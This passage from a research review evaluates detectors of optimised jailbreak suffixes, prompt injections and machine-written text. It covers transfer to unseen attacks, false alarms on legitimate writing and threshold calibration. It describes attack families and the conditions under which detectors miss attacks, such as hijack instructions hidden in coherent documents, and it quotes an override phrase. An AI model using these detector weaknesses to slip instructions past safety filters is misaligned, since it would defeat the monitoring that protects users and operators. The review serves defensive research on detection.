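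The training set contained 419,429 distinct suffixes, all from GCG or two versions of AmpleGCG, a model trained to write similar strings. The classifier still needed hand-written corrections. One rule clears a flagged segment if the segments on both sides are clean, and another clears any segment that is just the word "question" or "answer". By comparison, the running sum needs a threshold, a system prompt and access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

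Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not train a text classifier, so their experiments don't show how a well-trained one would do on the perplexity-matched benchmark. SPD is only a small substitute for one. The results suggest that a good hand-written statistic recovers much of the detection performance that perplexity filters lost to fluent suffixes, but raises too many false alarms to be used alone.

CUSUM theory suggests combining the two approaches. The classical test adds up the logarithm of the density ratio between observations after the change and before it. With the correct ratio and independent observations, it has the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that entropy is only a stand-in for this ratio and that successive tokens are far from independent. A classifier trained on individual tokens could estimate the ratio, and the running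 sum could accumulate its estimates. Replacing entropy with surprise raised F1 by nearly six points on LLaMA-2-7B, so a better signal might raise it further. But the estimates would depend on which optimisers produced the training examples, a problem the untrained version largely avoids.

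## Do learned detectors recognise optimisers absent from their training?

A detector trained on text from GCG and BEAST can recognise text from a new optimiser only if it shares some feature with the training text that natural text lacks. There may be no such feature, in which case the detector's scores for the new text are largely accidental.

There is some evidence that optimised text has traces that random gibberish lacks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used GCG to attack a safety classifier built on DeBERTa, then compared its scores with Llama Guard's. The scores differed enough to flag 37 of 49 prompts with GCG suffixes, but only 6 of 49 with random suffixes of the same length. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that GCG suffixes activate similar features inside a model, overlapping with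 each other three to five times as much as with random strings. But neither paper compares one optimiser with another, so neither tests whether detection transfers between them.

Different optimisers might still leave a common trace because they share a task. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that attacks on a text classifier, whether they change characters, words or whole sentences, all start with a text the classifier got right and keep its meaning. An adversarial text is therefore an isolated error among similar texts that the classifier mostly handles correctly, so another small edit will often restore the right answer. A detector can test whether small edits change the classifier's answer without knowing which words a particular attack tends to use.

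### Four kinds of shift

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least four different tests.

| What is new | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The optimised texts | Train on GCG, test on AdvPrompter |
| Source of natural text | The natural texts | Train on chatbot questions, test on office emails |
| Target model | The strings that the same optimiser finds, and any features the detector takes from the target | Train on attacks against Llama, test on attacks against Qwen |
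| Domain | Both classes at once | Train on film reviews, test on news |

A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), for example, reports that its jailbreak detector loses little accuracy "out of distribution", but that test uses new attacker goals, not new methods of attack. Hawkins and colleagues come closer to testing new methods by leaving out one type of jailbreak at a time and training on all the others. Alshaalan and Rodrigues included all five optimisers in both the training and test data of their main cross-validation, so only their separate left-out test measures performance on new optimisers.

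In the starkest result for suffix attacks on chatbots, Candogan and colleagues' detector on Vicuna caught none of the attacks from an optimiser left out of its training. Wang and colleagues' detector of altered reviews did much better on three unseen attacks, but two of them closely resembled attacks in its training set.

### Swapped words and typos

Mosca and colleagues built a detector that looks for fragility. It removes one word at a time from a text and measures how strongly the target classifier still prefers its original verdict. For word i, the score is

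WDR(i) = z*(i) − z′(i)

where z*(i) is the classifier's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for the original verdict once word i is gone, and z′(i) is the highest logit for any other verdict. A negative score means that removing the word changes the verdict.

In one example, an attack changed "the worst trash I have ever seen" to "the tough trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke" to "a silly joke", and the classifier then classified the review as positive. Removing "tough" gives a score of −3.64. When "worst" is removed from the original review, the classifier still classifies it as negative, by a margin of 3.43. A separate tree-based classifier uses the sorted scores for all the words to decide whether the text is adversarial.

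Mosca and colleagues trained this detector on PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms one at a time, and tested it on three other word-swapping attacks. IGA is a genetic search, and BAE uses BERT to propose replacements that suit the context. The table gives percentages for two detectors, one trained and tested on IMDb reviews and the other on AG News articles.

| Attack | IMDb, F1 | IMDb, recall | AG News, F1 | AG News, recall |
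|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (used in training) | 92.1 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| IGA | 88.5 | 95.5 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| BAE | 88.0 | 96.3 | 86.4 | 94.5 |

The detectors caught the new attacks about as often as the one they had trained on, but F1 fell for IGA and BAE because of false alarms. Recall and F1, which is averaged over both classes here, imply that the IMDb detector flagged about 10% of the original reviews in the PWWS test and about 20% in the BAE test. BAE may have succeeded mainly on reviews whose classification already depended on very few words.

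A change of domain hurt detection more than any new attack did. On short excerpts from film reviews, the IMDb detector's F1 fell to 74.1% even against PWWS, with an implied false positive rate of about 36%. In a short text, an original word often determines the classification on its own, just as a substituted one does. Changing the target model had a mixed effect. The IMDb detector's F1 fell to about 84% on two older kinds of neural network but held steady on BERT, while the AG News detector's F1 stayed above 91% on all three.

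None of these attacks makes typos. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, included one that does. Their detector picks the 20 words that most influence the target classifier, masks each in turn and measures how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves:

sensitivity = 1 − cosine(representation before masking, representation after masking)

The average sensitivity was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for originals. A small neural network takes the sensitivities in word order, along with each word's influence, and classifies the text. Tuck and Verma trained it on one attack at a time and got the following F1 scores.

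| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BertAttack | Tested on DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.839 | 0.915 |
| BertAttack | 0.875 | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.649 | 0.943 |

The detector trained on DeepWordBug's typos scored 0.943 on those typos but 0.649 on BertAttack's contextual substitutions. BertAttack is harder to detect, and even the detector trained on it scored only 0.844, so training on a different attack accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.29 drop. The detector trained on TextFooler did almost as well on BertAttack as the detector trained on BertAttack.

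Tuck and Verma suggest that transfer from a weak attack to a strong one is inherently limited, and another of their results points to a more specific explanation. For the two word-swapping attacks, methods that located the altered words better also tended to detect more accurately (rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52). DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, showed no such relationship, so a detector trained on typos may be learning a cue that fluent substitutions do not produce.

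An older method in the same comparison, which measures how sharply the classifier's loss rises around a text, did no worse on new attacks. Its F1 stayed between 0.829 and 0.839 whichever attack was used to set its threshold. But its F1 fell from 0.913 to 0.755 when it was moved from Yelp reviews to IMDb, while that of GPS barely changed (0.883 to 0.878). An operator choosing between the two would need to know whether to expect new attacks or a new kind of text.

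### Leaving out whole datasets

In the experiments above, one team generated all the attacks, usually with the same toolkit. Fomin tested detectors on data that many groups had collected. His classifiers detect malicious prompts, which overlap only partly with optimised ones. The 18 datasets consist mainly of plain harmful requests, role-play jailbreaks, instructions planted in documents, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary text. A search algorithm produced few if any of the attacks. The results are therefore indirect evidence about optimisers, but they are the best available evidence of how much an ordinary test split can overstate a detector's performance.

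His leave-one-dataset-out test had 17 rounds because he merged two nearly identical datasets. Its results differed from those of ordinary cross-validation for all four language models that supplied the activations.

| Model supplying the activations | AUROC, ordinary split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
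| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. The left-out figure of 0.912 may slightly understate how well the classifiers rank texts, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers that may not use the same scale.

Recall also varied widely around the averages. Without training on InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool outputs, the classifier caught 98.9% of it with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model. Recall was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, both collections of plain harmful requests. On Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, it was 99.5% when other Mosscap prompts were in the training data and 79.4% when they were not.

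To find out how much the classifiers relied on dataset quirks, Fomin split the activations into more interpretable features and retrained without each dataset in turn. For each feature he calculated

retention = the lowest value, over all left-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with every dataset)

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters equally whichever datasets are present. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so the exact share means little. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts separated malicious from harmless prompts well overall, and a simple check of how often each feature appears in the two classes would not have flagged them.

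Fomin also left entire categories of attack out of training, which is closer to testing a detector on a new kind of optimiser. Recall on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the detector could no longer train on AdvBench when tested on HarmBench, or the reverse. For jailbreaks and planted instructions, leaving out the whole category lowered recall by only about one point more than leaving out one dataset. Most of the loss in those categories came from unfamiliar data rather than an unfamiliar type of attack.

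He then ran several released detectors on the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of each category that they flagged. For comparison, it includes his own Llama classifier, which he always tested on datasets left out of its training.

| Category | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset v2 | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
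| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 73.6 | 96.6 | 71.2 |
| Planted instructions | 37.3 | 27.4 | 8.0 | >99.9 | 66.7 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 82.4 | 6.8 |

Some of these failures involve text the detector was not designed to flag. ProtectAI's detector looks for prompt injection, so missing a plainly worded harmful request is not a serious fault. Missing 92% of planted instructions is much worse, since it is designed to detect them. Deepset's detector misses very little, but only because it flags nearly every input.

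### Why a ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Suppose a detector gives natural texts scores of −5, −4 and −3 and optimised texts scores of 1 and 2, and raises an alarm at 0 or above. In a new domain, every score drops by 4. The optimised texts still rank above all the natural ones, so the AUROC is still 1, but they now score −3 and −2 and no longer trigger the alarm. If every score rises by 4 instead, the AUROC is still 1, but two of the three natural texts trigger false alarms. AUROC depends only on how texts rank within the new domain, so shifting every score equally doesn't affect it, but the shift can change which texts cross a threshold carried over from the old domain.

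*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this on prompt-injection detectors, again mostly with human-written attacks. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept that threshold while changing the type of attack. "Hijack" attacks are instructions planted in an email or table that make the model do something unintended but not obviously harmful, such as answering in code. The last detector in the table is Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model that Biswas prompted to judge whether a text contained an injection.

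| Detector | Attack type | AUROC | Attacks missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Standalone injections | 0.942 | 53.2% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Jailbreaks | 0.993 | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Hijacks | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Jailbreaks | 0.986 | 13.6% | 1.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Hijacks | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen as judge | Standalone injections | 0.960 | 31.2% | 1.0% |
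| Qwen as judge | Hijacks | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |

Prompt Guard ranked jailbreaks almost perfectly, but its frozen threshold flagged a sixth of the harmless prompts in that test. The Qwen judge still ranked hijacks well, but its scores had shifted down, so it missed four fifths of them. ProtectAI's ranking of hijacks was worse than chance, so no threshold could have fixed it.

Biswas describes the judge's result as purely a calibration failure, which is probably too generous. The false positive rate had dropped to 0.1%, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks, but an AUROC of 0.909 does not guarantee high recall at a 1% false positive rate. Operators can restore the 1% rate by resetting the threshold on a sample of natural text from the new domain. This requires no new attacks, but operators would still not know how many attacks they were missing.

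The paper's headline finding is that the detectors are highly confident when they miss attacks. Biswas defines severity as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability that the text is an attack. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and attack type with enough misses to measure. Much of this follows from the thresholds. ProtectAI's threshold was 0.028, so its severity could not have been less than 0.97. The average p over all attacks, caught or missed, is better evidence. For hijacks it was 0.15 with ProtectAI and 0.003 with Prompt Guard, so the detectors did score most of these attacks as clearly safe.

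An ordinary calibration check can miss this. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the texts to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being attacks really are attacks. Prompt Guard's average calibration error on a test of planted scams and misinformation was only 0.06, because 778 of the 838 texts were harmless and correctly scored low. On the attacks alone, Biswas measures an error of 0.91. But a detector that gave every text a 7% probability would be perfectly calibrated on that test set and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. The 0.91 therefore shows that attacks get low scores, but it is weak evidence of miscalibration.

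Another experiment suggests why ProtectAI's scores fell. Biswas took harmless-sounding injected instructions and surrounded them with 600 characters of either an ordinary document or meaningless padding. ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Both contexts were the same length, so the detector was reacting to the coherence of the surrounding text. When Biswas ran the injections on two live models, those that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

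### Detectors of machine-written text

Researchers have tested transfer more systematically in detectors of machine-written text. The statistical problem is the same, with a new language model in place of a new optimiser, though the text is usually not optimised. In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained a RoBERTa classifier on text from one model, tested it on text from others, and obtained these F1 scores.

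| Trained on | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-2 | Claude | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.97 | 70.3 | 62.9 | 94.7 |
| PaLM-2 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| Claude | 96.8 | 83.9 | 99.8 | 89.8 |
| Llama-2 | 99.5 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 99.5 |

With these older generators, training on PaLM-2 text prepared the classifier well for GPT-3.5 text, but training on GPT-3.5 text prepared it badly for PaLM-2 text. Similarity between the two sources can't fully explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. One set of training texts may contain an easy cue that the other source lacks. If the classifier can separate its training texts using that cue, training does not push it to learn others.

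Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with attacks. They perturbed machine-written text with DeepWordBug, TextFooler and TextBugger. A classifier trained on unaltered machine text had an F1 of 64.3 on the perturbed text. One trained on perturbed text scored between 87.0 and 91.5 on text altered in other ways, such as by paraphrasing.

*DetectRL* also reports an extreme case of a threshold that did not transfer. Fast-DetectGPT computes a fixed statistic from a language model's probabilities, so only its threshold can be adjusted. Its F1 on Llama-2's writing was 69.1 when the threshold was set on Llama-2's writing, but 1.2 when it was set on Claude's. The AUROC was 0.77 in both cases because the statistic was the same.

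By 2026, detectors had become better at ranking machine-written texts above human ones, but they still missed many at low false positive rates. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats the sequence of token probabilities as a signal and trains a network on its fluctuations at different scales. On texts from the 11 generators used in training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught only 54.7% of machine-written texts. Two older detectors in the same test, Binoculars and RADAR, had similar AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83, but at the same false positive rate Binoculars caught 35.8% and RADAR less than 1%.

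### Three possible remedies

Training on more varied attacks can improve a detector's transfer to some kinds of unfamiliar text and worsen it for others. Liu and colleagues compared a version of their detector trained on plain machine text with one that also saw attacked text and a wider range of generation settings. On medical and legal writing, which neither version had seen, the wider training raised the average AUROC from 0.826 to 0.956. On newer generators, it lowered the average for all four model families tested, including from 0.877 to 0.818 for Claude Sonnet. Liu and colleagues think the attacked examples blurred the boundary between human and machine writing. A developer therefore has to test each kind of shift separately.

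Generating varied attacks also takes a lot of compute, but random strings are a poor substitute for training a discriminator. They did help in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2024), which added them to the training prompts of a classifier that detects unsafe requests. Random suffixes had cut an earlier classifier's F1 from 70.5 to 47.2, but they lowered the new one's by at most 0.2. This worked because the random strings appeared on both safe and unsafe prompts, so the classifier learned to ignore them. A discriminator has to detect optimised strings rather than ignore them. Labelling random strings as optimised text would teach it to recognise gibberish, which a perplexity limit already does, and GCG suffixes are measurably different from random ones.

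Another remedy is to take features from the target model, as the word-removal and masking detectors do. An attacker can change the wording freely but still has to affect the target, so these features should be harder to avoid. They helped with word-swapping attacks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports similar results for nine types of jailbreak prompt tested on the chat model Guanaco-13B. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.01 to 0.96, so for one type it ranked nearly every jailbreak as less suspicious than ordinary prompts. The paper's own method, which uses signals from the target model, had AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.93.

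Access to the target model does not guarantee that a detector will generalise. Candogan and colleagues' detector failed on new optimisers despite using the target's token probabilities, and Fomin's classifiers learned dataset quirks despite using activations. Relying on token probabilities or activations also ties the detector to a particular model. In the experiment on disagreement between safety classifiers, GCG suffixes stood out from random ones in three of the six pairs of classifiers, and all three included DeBERTa, the classifier under attack.

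The last remedy is to train a detector on natural text alone and flag anything unlike it. Such a one-class detector needs no examples of attacks, so every optimiser is equally unseen to it. A perplexity limit is the simplest example, and more elaborate versions are also weak against attacks that resemble ordinary text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a detector on attacks designed to look harmless, without giving it any examples of them, and its accuracy was 11.2%. Fewer than ten examples from each cluster of attacks were enough to fix the problem. This may be the most useful result for operators, who can often collect a few examples of a new attack, but a detector that needs those examples is being quickly retrained and still doesn't recognise an unseen optimiser.

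One-class detectors also depend even more heavily on the natural sample than two-class detectors do. Without attack examples in training, they can't learn that an unusual email looks nothing like an attack, so they tend to flag it.

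## Which legitimate texts do learned filters wrongly reject?

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, and 0.1% of them contain optimised text. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest prompts, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are right. In general,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of prompts that are optimised, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be right, the filter could flag only 950 honest prompts, which is a false positive rate of 0.095%, or about one in 1,050.

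Few detectors come close to that. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors, which look for text that tries to override a model's instructions. The best classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on a test set that was about half attacks. Its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack, 43% if one in 100 were, and 7% if one in 1,000 were.

The false positive rate also varies by subject, so an average can be misleading. The same classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts but 31% of harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. If prompts about these subjects made up 5% of honest traffic, they would account for more than half of the false positives.

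Much of the evidence on legitimate text comes from prompt-injection classifiers and detectors of machine-written text, not from filters trained on optimised text. All three learn from labelled examples and can pick up similar shortcuts, but each is trained to reject a different kind of text. The results below therefore help identify which kinds of legitimate writing are at risk, but the false-positive rates may not apply to filters trained on optimised text.

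### Honest prompts that sound like attacks

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in prompt injections, such as "ignore". Li and Liu found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then used GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers to remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three.

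The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | NotInject | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 13.3 | 9.2 | 79.1 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |

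The 339 prompts in NotInject are all harmless but contain trigger words. ProtectAI's detector shows the clearest sign of relying on such words, since its false positive rate is three times as high on NotInject as on other harmless prompts. Prompt Guard flagged nearly three quarters of the other harmless prompts too, so trigger words were only part of its problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one NotInject prompt, but a filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score on NotInject, and Llama Guard 3 also missed most of the attacks.

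Newer guard models do much better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But 339 prompts are too few to show that a model's false-alarm rate is low enough for a busy chatbot. Even with no false alarms in a sample of that size, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.9%, more than nine times the one-in-1,050 rate calculated above.

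NotInject's sentences were also written around chosen words, and people may not write that way. Shire and Kim therefore selected 872 harmless prompts by topic from three public collections and added 600 that they wrote to resemble attacks. Their DeBERTa classifier flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the 600 they wrote. Their simplest classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, flagged a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

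Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. At thresholds that kept DeBERTa's F1 at 0.95 or higher, the false positive rate on the public prompts never fell below 22.6%. In one training run, about a third of the harmless prompts in this test scored above 0.9, well inside the range for attacks.

DeBERTa wrongly flagged prompts more often when their wording resembled an instruction. It flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained phrases like "act as a" or "run the following script", compared with 25% of the others. The false positive rate also varied by source, at 37% for prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% for OpenAssistant and 5% for Dolly. LMSYS had contributed nothing to the classifier's natural sample, while the other two had contributed paraphrased prompts. This is consistent with a classifier accepting what its natural sample covers, but coverage can't be the whole explanation,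 because Dolly contributed less than half as much as OpenAssistant and had a lower false positive rate.

The rate can be lower than 31%. ProtectAI's detector flagged 8.3% of the same public prompts and caught 86% of the attacks in the main test, but it also flagged 41% of the prompts written to resemble attacks.

### Code, specialist documents and unfamiliar formats

Shire and Kim also tested their classifiers on 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks from each of four fields. The table shows the percentages flagged by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and by the word-frequency classifier.

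| Field | DistilBERT, harmless | DistilBERT, attacks | Word frequencies, harmless | Word frequencies, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Law | 25.4 | 99.2 | 25.2 | 96.8 |
| Finance | 1.0 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 99.6 |
| Code | 2.9 | 43.5 | 0.4 | 91.6 |

Legal text caused far more false alarms than code did. The legal texts came from European Court of Human Rights cases, so the result may not apply to a lawyer's questions to a chatbot. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate also varied widely between training runs. On code, DistilBERT instead missed more than half of the attacks.

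Candogan and colleagues' detector, which learned from optimised attacks, flagged most prompts asking a model to write a program until they added some of these prompts to its training set. Shire and Kim's harmless examples were existing code, and their detector uses different signals. A low false positive rate on one kind of technical text is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

The format of a harmless prompt can affect whether a filter rejects it as much as the content does. Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of their harmless prompts in three ways each. DeBERTa had flagged 38% of the full set from which these prompts came. It flagged 72% of the prompts when they were inside JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data, 80% when they were surrounded by other text, and 92% when they followed an opening that resembled a system prompt. An unfamiliar format therefore roughly doubled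 the false alarms. ProtectAI's rate also about doubled, from 22% to 45%.

All of these prompts already touched on subjects such as security or model behaviour, so filters would probably reject ordinary JSON less often. The system-prompt opening may also have made some prompts more like attacks, since nobody independently checked that they kept their meaning. Still, AI agents read a lot of tool output in JSON, and a filter trained mainly on chat messages could interrupt them often.

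*PIDS-Bench* has no separate results for server logs, poetry or identifiers such as order numbers. A learned filter could wrongly reject any of these if the natural sample contains few examples of them. A poem with unusual word order might share features with a readable optimised suffix, and a string of part numbers might resemble a gibberish one.

### Typos and other languages

A filter trained on optimised text is likely to flag some honest misspellings unless its sample of natural text contains many of them. Wang and colleagues' detector, a filter of this kind, easily learned to recognise one attack's misspellings, and honest ones contain much the same cue.

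Languages can become shortcuts in the same way. Some jailbreaks translate a harmful request into Zulu, and *Beyond AUROC* includes them among its twelve attack families. If the only Zulu in a filter's training set came from such attacks, the filter could learn to treat Zulu itself as suspicious. Adding harmless Zulu prompts would correct this, but messages that mix languages are harder to cover because there are so many combinations. Shire and Kim tested only English, so their false positive rates do not measure this problem.

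### Second-language writing and dialect

The evidence on second-language writers comes from detectors of machine-written text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven such detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors in that study wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and those essays had low perplexity.

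*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, also reports an experiment in which ChatGPT rewrote the essays. False alarms fell sharply when it made the students' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and rose when it simplified the American essays. The false alarms were therefore probably due partly to vocabulary, not just to the subjects the two groups wrote about.

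These results are three years old, and those from newer detectors are more mixed. Al Ali and colleagues tested a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the Chinese students' essays and none of the Americans', so the gap was smaller but still large. The essays have been public since the original study, so the detector's developers could have trained on them.

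In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias against learners. The detector Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by learners and 1% of essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of the learners' 29 essays and one of the native speakers' 29. A detector they trained flagged 48% of learners' essays and 28% of the children's, but the children's essays contained a special space character. With ordinary spaces instead, it flagged 58% of the children's essays.

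Genre mattered more than native language. The simplest detector, trained mostly on news and magazines, flagged 9% of language learners' essays and 6% of children's essays, but 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts that predated ChatGPT, the false positive rate varied widely by detector: below 0.1% for Binoculars, 17% for MAGE, 93% for a RoBERTa classifier and 100% for the worst statistical rule. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so these figures do not measure bias against non-native speakers.

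Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor. Editing reduced MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and subject were the same in both versions, so style alone caused these changes. One of the three authors works for the company that did the editing.

Evidence on dialect is weaker. Recall figures in *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) appear to show that one detector recognised 35% of texts in Standard American English as human, 26% in Singaporean English and 20% in African American English. The paper also reports precision values that are hard to reconcile with a test containing only human-written text, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

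Filters for optimised text may not disadvantage the same writers as detectors of machine-written text. Many of those detectors flag predictable wording, while a filter trained on gibberish learns to flag surprising wording. A learner's limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. Al Ali and colleagues found that the first effect was stronger in the English essays and the second in the Czech ones. A filter trained on gibberish might therefore be lenient towards the Chinese students and harsh towards learners of Czech.

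### Thresholds on real user prompts

Even a detector that ranks texts well can raise too many false alarms if its developer sets the threshold on unusually tidy prompts. *Beyond AUROC* tested this with detectors of jailbreaks, some of which had optimised suffixes. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same threshold to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

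The table shows the results for the chat model Llama 2. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. GradSafe compares the model's gradients on a prompt with those on known safe and unsafe examples. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, layer by layer. The attack columns show the average detection rate over the twelve families.

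| Detector | Real prompts flagged at the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught at the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught at a 5% threshold set on real prompts | Attacks caught at a 1% threshold set on real prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

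The Dolly thresholds came from only 200 prompts, so some error was likely, but *Beyond AUROC* calculates that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. The problem recurred with WildChat, another collection of real prompts, where 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rates close to their targets, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. With a 1% target, none of the detectors that use the model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any of the four models tested, although their AUROCs reached 0.96. In the opening example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

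A small change in the threshold can sharply change the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK detected 11% of SAA attacks, a family that uses optimised suffixes, at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Reporting either result alone would be misleading.

### Are perplexity limits fairer?

Alon and Kamfonas found that a plain perplexity limit mostly flags short or unusual prompts, including code and other languages. A trained filter can learn that code is normal, as Candogan and colleagues' filter did, but only if its training sample of natural text contains code. Adding code examples would not make a perplexity limit accept code, although an operator could exempt it by hand.

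The trained filter also wrongly rejects some texts that a perplexity limit would rarely reject. A fluent question about how system prompts work has low perplexity, so a perplexity limit lets it through, but a classifier trained on attacks can reject it because of its vocabulary. Operators who replace one filter with the other may therefore get complaints from different users.

A trained filter will not necessarily catch more optimised text in return. At a 1% false positive target in *Beyond AUROC*, windowed perplexity, a fixed rule, caught every SAA attack on three of the four models because the attacks' suffixes were unreadable. The linear probe caught none on any model, but it was trained on harmful requests without such suffixes, so it is a poor representative of a filter trained on optimised text.

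### Broader natural data

The obvious remedy is to train the filter on more legitimate texts of the kinds it wrongly rejects. Li and Liu found an easy way to look for candidates, which was to give their detector each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of the flagged tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences included.

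The retrained detector flagged 12.7% of NotInject, down from 35.7%, and caught slightly more attacks. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new data lowered the rate only to 31.9%. However, the new training sentences closely resembled the test sentences, because GPT-4o-mini had written both sets by building harmless sentences around one, two or three suspicious words.

*PIDS-Bench* suggests that this resemblance matters a great deal. When Shire and Kim expanded their training set with 419 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference, so more of the same material would probably not have helped.

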